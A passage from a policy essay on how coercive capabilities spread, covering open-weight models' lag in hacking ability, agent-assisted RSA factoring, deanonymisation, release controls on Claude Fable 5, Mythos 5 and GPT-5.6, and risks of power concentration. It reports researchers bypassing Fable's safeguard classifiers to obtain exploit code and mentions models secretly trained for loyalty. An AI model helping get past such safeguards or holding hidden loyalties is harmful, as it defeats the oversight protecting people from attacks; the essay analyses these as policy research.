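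Britain's AISI tested hacking ability in two ways. It gave models 70 separate tasks, ranging from ones a technically minded beginner could do to ones that need a decade's experience. It also had models carry out long attacks by themselves on simulated company networks. The attack on one network has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on the separate tasks and nearly seven on that network. AISI put the overall lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. It treated the networks as weaker evidence because there were few of them. They also lacked defenders who fight back.

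The institute cautioned in its July estimate that two closed models released in April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps it had seen, and that nobody knew how soon open models would follow. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) provided the first evidence that month. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32, while the best American models reached 28.5. On a separate test of 41 browser flaws, the best models gained full control of the target in an average of 20 cases, and Kimi K3 in none.

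Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that by October GLM-5.3 had reached the level of closed models from six or seven months earlier. That dates those closed models to March or April, around the time Mythos Preview was announced.

| Measured by, 2026 | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields combined | About 8 |
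| Epoch AI, May | Best since January | General index | 4 on average |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Several fields combined | About 6 |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 |
| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index | 2 at release, 3 a month later |
| AISI, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Hacking | About 5 |

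The three organisations that test hacking give fairly similar estimates of the gap, roughly four to seven months, and the institute's latest results suggest that it has broadly held. The general estimates differ more. Neither kind of estimate necessarily applies to other dangerous skills. Zhang cites a test by OpenAI in which an open-weight model it published in August 2025 came within 1.2 percentage points of its best closed model on practical knowledge about biological risks.

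All of these lags are measured from the day a closed model becomes public. The company has the model before release, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A person with one ordinary computer has to wait longer than the table suggests, because the leading open models need a rack of expensive chips. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year. Zhang reports that Epoch estimates the open-weight lag at six months to a year, but cites this finding about consumer hardware as the source.

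A lead of a few months gives defenders little time, especially if their users run software as old as that of Coruna's later victims.

### Codebreaking on idle computers

Codebreaking was long the work of signals agencies, and one of them was the first to discover RSA, now one of the most widely used encryption systems. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at Britain's GCHQ, found the idea in 1973, and the agency kept it secret. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, three academics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found it independently in 1977 and published it. Schneier expected the NSA's techniques to spread in the same way.

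An RSA public key contains a very large number, *n*, made by multiplying two secret prime numbers. Anyone may know *n*, but a person who can factor it, meaning recover the two primes, can read the messages. The fastest published method for ordinary computers is the number field sieve. The work it needs grows roughly as

exp(1.923 × (ln *n*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *n*)^(2/3)).

By this formula, factoring an 896-bit number takes about seven times as much work as factoring an 829-bit one. Compared with an 896-bit number, a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work, and a 2,048-bit number, a common size today, takes tens of billions of times as much.

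The public record for factoring an RSA number had stood at 829 bits since 2020. On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number with the company's coding agent, Devin. On 19 September Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) explains that the agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips, then used idle machines. Weis said that many organisations with large fleets of such chips could now break 1,024-bit keys.

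The method and the software were already public, so no secret had to leave an agency for this to happen. The specialist labour needed to make them run well on different hardware had been scarce. In Horowitz's terms, the coding agents removed much of the organisational barrier, while the financial barrier remained but was lowered by the use of idle machines. Lu and Weis did not need a team of cryptographers, though they were not typical members of the public, since both worked for companies that build these agents.

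Outsiders cannot work out the diffusion lag in this case, because signals intelligence agencies do not publish their results. The NSA may have passed 896 bits years ago, or it may never have thought the effort worthwhile. The public record shows only when people outside the agencies could do it.

### Naming, scoring and flagging people with a general model

General models also reduce the work of identifying people. The Harvard students who looked up strangers through camera glasses needed a language model only to pick a name out of search results. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models could connect pseudonymous accounts with named people from writing alone. In one test, they took users of the technology forum Hacker News whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages, removed the direct links, and asked the system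 to find the right page among many.

Across the tests, the best language-model method found up to 68% of the true matches at 90% precision, while the best older method found almost none. The forum users had chosen to reveal who they were, so people who work hard to stay anonymous would probably be harder to find.

The base rate matters for this method as it does for police cameras. If 1,000 accounts all have a matching profile in the collection, the system names about 680 people correctly and 76 wrongly. If only 100 of them have a match and the system still names the wrong person for 76, it would name about 68 correctly, so more than half of its answers would be wrong. A journalist's source who is correctly identified might lose a job, as might a stranger who is named by mistake.

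Scoring loan applicants used to require a developer with records of thousands of past loans. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (Bowen, Price and colleagues, 2024) tested general models from three leading companies on real mortgage applications, changing the applicant's race and credit score. Without special training, the models made recommendations that correlated strongly with lenders' actual decisions. They also recommended refusing Black applicants more often than otherwise identical white applicants. When the researchers instructed the models to be unbiased, the gap in approvals disappeared.

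That fix costs little, but it depends on somebody knowing it is needed. A small landlord could paste an application into a chatbot and ask whether to accept the applicant. The applicant might then have no screening company like SafeRent to sue and no credit bureau required to disclose a file, because the screening took place in a conversation on the landlord's computer.

AI companies also do predictive flagging. A developer that wants to stop customers from using its models for hacking or distillation has to monitor their requests and flag suspects on a very large scale. Closed release makes this possible, whereas nobody can monitor every copy of an open-weight model. A programmer wrongly flagged for distillation is in much the same position as the man ejected from Sainsbury's, and has to start by asking the company that made the mistake to correct it.

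## What the earlier cases suggest for controlling frontier AI

An AI company can block a suspicious customer only while its model runs on computers the company controls. Most of the American government's restrictions on frontier models in 2026 depended on that control. The older coercive capabilities give some idea of how long it will last and what governments can still do after companies lose it.

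### Six features compared

The table compares frontier models with four older capabilities. The lag for exploits is the time from when Google first saw Coruna to when criminals used it, and the lag for models concerns hacking skill.

| | Face recognition | Risk scores | Watchlists | Exploits | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who had it first | Firms and states together | Mostly private lenders | Agencies for terrorism, shops for theft | Agencies and their suppliers | AI companies |
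| Can the first holders keep others out? | No, since methods and many photographs are public | Partly, since bureaus hold the records | Partly, since the owner chooses who sees the list | Until a theft, leak or resale | Until someone publishes, steals or matches the model |
| What else a user needs | A list or collection of faces | Records of past payments | Staff who act on alerts | Almost nothing | Chips, or an account with a supplier |
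| Can regulators see the use? | Sometimes, through signs | Often, through refusal notices | Rarely | Usually only after an attack | Through the supplier, but not on private copies |
| Can defenders repair the weakness? | No, because people can't change their faces | Errors yes, bad inferences rarely | Yes, if the listed person finds out | Yes, by updating software | Fairly quickly for software, slowly for biology |
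| Lag | Little or none | No clear lag | Up to the list's owner | About 10 months | About 4 to 7 months |

Exploits are the closest match to frontier AI, at least when the concern is hacking. Like the criminals who used Coruna, someone who downloads an open-weight model does not need the skill or budget of its maker. Attacks using either tool also do the most damage to people who are late to update their software.

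The comparison with earlier cases is weaker for repair. An update made Coruna useless, but patching software doesn't disable an AI model, because its user can direct it to look for another flaw in the updated software. Defenders can run the same search, so the result depends on who looks first and how quickly fixes reach people.

Face recognition, risk scores and watchlists rely on records about particular people, so regulators can restrict these tools by controlling access to the records. A British car park operator, for example, can bill a driver only if the licensing agency releases a name and address. A model that writes exploits needs no such records, so controlling data would do little to stop it. It would also do little to stop a landlord from asking a chatbot to judge rental applicants, who supply the information themselves.

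To contain frontier models, a government has to bargain with the companies that hold them first, or compel those companies. It cannot contain the models by vetting its own staff or classifying its own research.

The use of an AI model is easier to see when the model runs on the company's servers. A model hosted this way resembles SafeRent's tenant score, because the company handles every request and a single change to the service reaches every customer. Once somebody publishes or steals the weights, the model resembles Coruna, and investigators learn about its use from the victims.

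The lags are also much shorter than some older ones. Number-plate recognition took about 17 years to go from working prototypes to BAA's bus lane at Heathrow. But New York's legislature did not pass its bill on private plate readers until 2026, 30 years after the bus lane, so a long lag does not mean anyone will use it to prepare.

### Vetted customers and guarded weights

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of vetted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work.

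Much of the difference lay in *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look like hacking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set them to block many requests that were probably harmless so that they would miss fewer dangerous ones. When they block a request, the customer gets a notice and an older model answers instead. A wrongly blocked request harms a programmer far less than a false alert harms a shopper whom staff throw out, so a low threshold is easier to defend here than in a supermarket. Anthropic also began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, which reduced those customers' privacy.

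Limited release works only if nobody steals the weights. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies, including their promises about preventing theft, against 65 criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

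These scores measure written promises, so a company with excellent security and a vague policy would score badly. The vagueness still matters because California requires large developers to publish such policies and can fine them up to $1 million for violating them, so a company can lower its risk of a fine by promising less. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, so even their boards may have trouble finding out whether staff are keeping the promises.

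### Voluntary tests and an export order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that directs officials to design a voluntary scheme for testing AI models before release. The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of hacking ability. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

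Early testing can find dangers while the developer still controls every copy of the model. But it also gives one more organisation access, and the NSA has lost a dangerous tool before. The order requires protections against leaks and disloyal insiders, but outsiders cannot judge those protections.

The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. Just Security, a law and policy site, argued that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing scheme without statutory authority, and the order cites none. Ten days later, the administration used a different power.

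On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive covering Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, explains that the Commerce Department had required a licence for exporting the models to any foreign person. The department in effect treated a foreigner's use of a model on Anthropic's servers as an export. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

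The letter did not detail the security concern. Anthropic later said the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could write the same code.

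Anthropic had a strong interest in reaching that result, but others can repeat the test on the same models. If the result is right, the directive denied customers something they could get elsewhere, including from a developer outside American control. Officials may have feared that the bypass would open up more dangerous abilities, though Anthropic said it did not.

The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Both models returned on 1 July. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted ordinary coding more often. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Bove, Fortune, 2026).

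The episode showed how quickly a government can withdraw a hosted model. Nobody could have withdrawn Coruna this way. The episode also gave AI companies a reason to check who their customers are. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality. With such checks, Anthropic could have kept its American customers connected. But the checks would also be a form of screening delegated to private companies, so a rule against the spread of one coercive capability would expand the use of another.

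### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned a general launch of GPT-5.6, but on 26 June, at the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the company had not expected the government to approve each customer or limit the launch to around 20 partners.

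OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that the strongest version had found bugs and some building blocks of exploits in two browsers, but had not built a complete exploit on its own in the tests. The company objected that this kind of process keeps good tools from defenders and said it should not become the long-term default. The administration cleared a broad launch in early July, after a delay of about two weeks.

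No statute required OpenAI to accept the request, but it had just seen the government take a competitor's products off the market. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the threat of similar treatment makes the scheme voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same view from the political right. That description seems fair for June, when the government decided in practice who could use two companies' best models. It is harder to tell how the system has worked since, because the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it.

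*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), a Lawfare article from October, lists what remained unclear about the framework, including which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether companies may still share models with other governments. Limits on such sharing could directly affect safety, since Britain's AI Security Institute was among the bodies that tested Fable's safeguards before its launch. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the campaign group Protect Democracy has sued to enforce its request for information about the framework. Without the framework's text, the public cannot tell whether officials treat competing developers alike.

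Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a separate, voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September, covering their internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Audits could fill part of the gap that Stelling and colleagues found. But Foodstuffs also hired an outside evaluator for its face recognition trial, and the comparison stores still stopped sending in data, so the audits' value will depend heavily on what the auditors can demand.

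None of these measures can recall an open-weight model. Khawam argues that export controls can help after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are probably the most important one, because the largest models need so many of them. A ban on publishing weights would face legal obstacles in the United States. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating such models. The First Amendment clearly protects research papers, but courts have not settled how far it protects the models themselves.

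### Using the delay to prepare

If a capability is going to spread anyway, a government can use the delay to prepare. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, made this case in 2025 in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She rejects the argument that AI will become good enough at coding and science to help people attack infrastructure or make new biological weapons, that enough people would want to do so, and that governments must therefore keep such models from spreading.

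Toner objects to the last step. The cost of reaching a given level of ability keeps falling, so a lasting ban would have to cover more and more people with ordinary computers, and enforcing it would require increasing surveillance of how they use those computers. She prefers to use what she calls an *adaptation buffer*, the period between a capability's first demonstration, usually at high cost, and its wide availability.

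Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, describe what societies could do with that time. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a capability, given how far it has spread. Measures can work when someone tries to misuse the model, when the misuse first does damage, or when the damage spreads. If attackers targeted a hospital's computers, police could pursue them, and the hospital could install software updates and keep offline backups so that operations can go ahead if its computers are locked.

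A simple model shows what delay and preparation each contribute. Suppose that defenders start work as soon as the first company has the capability, and that the others get it after a lag of *L* months. Defenders halve the repairable part of the problem every *h* months, while a share *n* of systems never gets repaired. The share still exposed when the capability spreads is

*n* + (1 − *n*) × 2^(−*L*/*h*).

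The figures below are invented, and assume that 10% of people never get the protection.

| Defence | Time to halve the repairable part | Exposed after a 5-month lag | Exposed after a 10-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software with slow updates | 2 months | 26% | 13% |
| Software with faster updates | 1 month | 13% | 10% |
| A new vaccine | 24 months | 88% | 77% |

With a five-month lag, updating twice as fast protects as many people as doubling the lag. Once updates are fast, neither further speed nor a longer lag helps much, because nearly everyone still exposed belongs to the 10% who never update. Most of Coruna's later victims were in that group, and needed a newer phone or one that updated itself.

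The American order of 2 June provides for some adaptation as well as testing. It sets up a clearinghouse through which agencies and companies find software flaws and distribute fixes. It also tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. These organisations have few specialists, so helping them may do more good than giving another tool to a large bank.

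*To defend against malicious AI* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) proposes defending systems with AI models that learn what normal activity looks like, flag departures from it and respond before people notice. This would be predictive flagging on a very large scale. As at banks, most alerts would probably be false, and a system that acts without waiting for a person would sometimes cut off innocent users.

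The vaccine row in the table shows why many people think adaptation is not enough. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain approved the first widely tested vaccine that December. This was extraordinarily fast, but most of the world waited much longer for doses. In the model, a vaccine that takes two years to halve exposure would need a five-year lag to do as well as slow software updates with a five-month lag. Nothing in the record of open-weight models suggests a lag of five years.

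People can prepare for biological attacks before they know which germ to expect. Hospitals can stock masks, building owners can improve ventilation, and companies that make DNA to order can check what customers order. DNA orders may also provide a physical bottleneck like the one that helped control nuclear weapons. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that nuclear controls were somewhat enforceable, at enormous cost, because the weapons depend on enriched uranium. Published model weights have no such bottleneck, but a person who wants to make a virus still needs materials and a laboratory.

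Toner's argument is persuasive for hacking, where defenders can work quickly and the lag is short whatever governments do. The case for withholding abilities is much stronger for biological weapons, even if doing so delays their spread by only a few years. A developer can leave dangerous data out of training or block some topics and still release the rest of the model to the public. The attempt to cut Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skill shows that the method may fail, so it needs testing before anyone publishes the weights.

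### Rules on use

A government can also regulate what people do with a model, regardless of who made it or how they got it. The June order tells the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers, under existing laws on identity fraud, hacking and wire fraud. This applies equally to a customer of OpenAI and to someone running a Chinese model at home.

Such rules are fairly easy to enforce against a shop or a lender, for the same reasons the polygraph act worked on employers. A court can seize the business's assets, and the people it turns away can complain. A gang that steals from phones may be unidentified and in another country. If the gang earns $1 million from an attack and police have a one-in-a-hundred chance of catching it, the penalty would have to exceed $100 million to make the attack unprofitable on average, and no court could collect that.

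Even a lawful user can be hard to regulate if nobody sees the use, as when a landlord asks a chatbot to compare two applicants. Requiring landlords to tell applicants and keep a record would help, as similar duties do with credit files. Filters that block hacking requests would not catch this use, because the landlord's request looks harmless.

Governments therefore need both kinds of rule, for different harms. Rules on use suit screening, where the user is usually a known business and the injured person is easy to find. Controls on release are more useful against hacking and biological weapons, where police may never find the user and one successful attack can harm thousands of people.

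### Does restriction give a few people too much power?

When an AI capability is kept from the public, some group still has it. In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups for the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that people who seize power have always needed help from soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that do those jobs could remove this check. The three worry especially about systems loyal to one leader, models secretly trained to be loyal to someone, and a small group having exclusive access to the strongest capabilities. Limited release creates this kind of exclusive access, if only for a while.

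The older cases support part of the worry, because restrictions such as the polygraph act and Clearview's settlement have often exempted the government. The framework for frontier models goes further, since the NSA sets the threshold in secret and the government may see the models first.

The Center for American Progress describes how an administration could abuse this power by secretly giving its own party early access to a powerful model before an election and denying it to the other party. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that officials who can hold up a company's revenue can extract concessions from it, including over what its models may output.

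There is no evidence that either has happened. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the June directive may have continued the administration's feud with Anthropic over military uses of Claude. The feud makes that plausible, but the Amazon report gave officials a separate reason to act, and two weeks later they also restricted OpenAI, which had no such quarrel with them. Because of the secrecy, outsiders would have difficulty telling an honest decision from a vindictive one.

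Companies can concentrate power too. Fortune (2026) reported criticism of Anthropic's limits on Fable 5's usefulness to AI researchers and developers. One critic called concentrating such capabilities "net negative for humanity". A company that withholds its best tools from competing researchers may be preventing misuse, protecting its lead, or both.

Publishing every model's weights would not spread power evenly either. Anyone could download them, but governments and large companies own far more chips than anyone else, so they could run far more copies. The lead that restriction protects is also short, at a few months for hacking. That lead could grow if the leading company used its unreleased models to build better ones, which would weaken this argument.

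Davidson and colleagues favour sharing access among several bodies that can check one another. Outside auditors, legislators, courts and other countries' testers could all have some access to a model without it being available to the public. The Center for American Progress would let a president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional vote to overturn the decision. Anthropic has also said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. Their agreement is not surprising, since the Center is a critic of the administration and the administration had just penalised Anthropic, but the proposal would also constrain later administrations.

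Experts take both dangers seriously. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025, showing them one another's reasoning between rounds. On average, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe by late 2030 above 10% for weapons and cyberattacks, and also above 10% for the centralisation of power, even if governments and companies took practical precautions. The definition of catastrophe was broad enough to include a loss of more than $100 billion as well as a million deaths. The experts estimated each danger separately, so the figures don't show how much a restriction that reduced one would increase the other.

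Another objection is *regulatory capture*, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Large companies can afford auditors, compliance staff and long talks with officials. A rule that developers must monitor their users would suit companies that sell access to hosted models, but publishers of open weights could not obey it. Six of the largest companies signed the September accord, and they will hire the auditors who check them.

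Supporters reply that the companies have knowledge the government lacks, and that rules aimed only at the most capable models spare small developers. The June directive did not favour Anthropic, which lost its two newest products for more than two weeks. Regulatory capture is a more serious risk in setting the details of a standard than in deciding to have one.

Anthropic is drafting one such standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, to rate how serious a bypass of a model's safeguards is. The rating would depend on how far the bypass takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. These criteria are sensible, and the first accounts for how far a capability has already spread. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would have scored low on that criterion, so Anthropic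 is helping to write a standard under which its own case would have looked minor. That doesn't make the standard wrong, but someone other than the developers should do the scoring.
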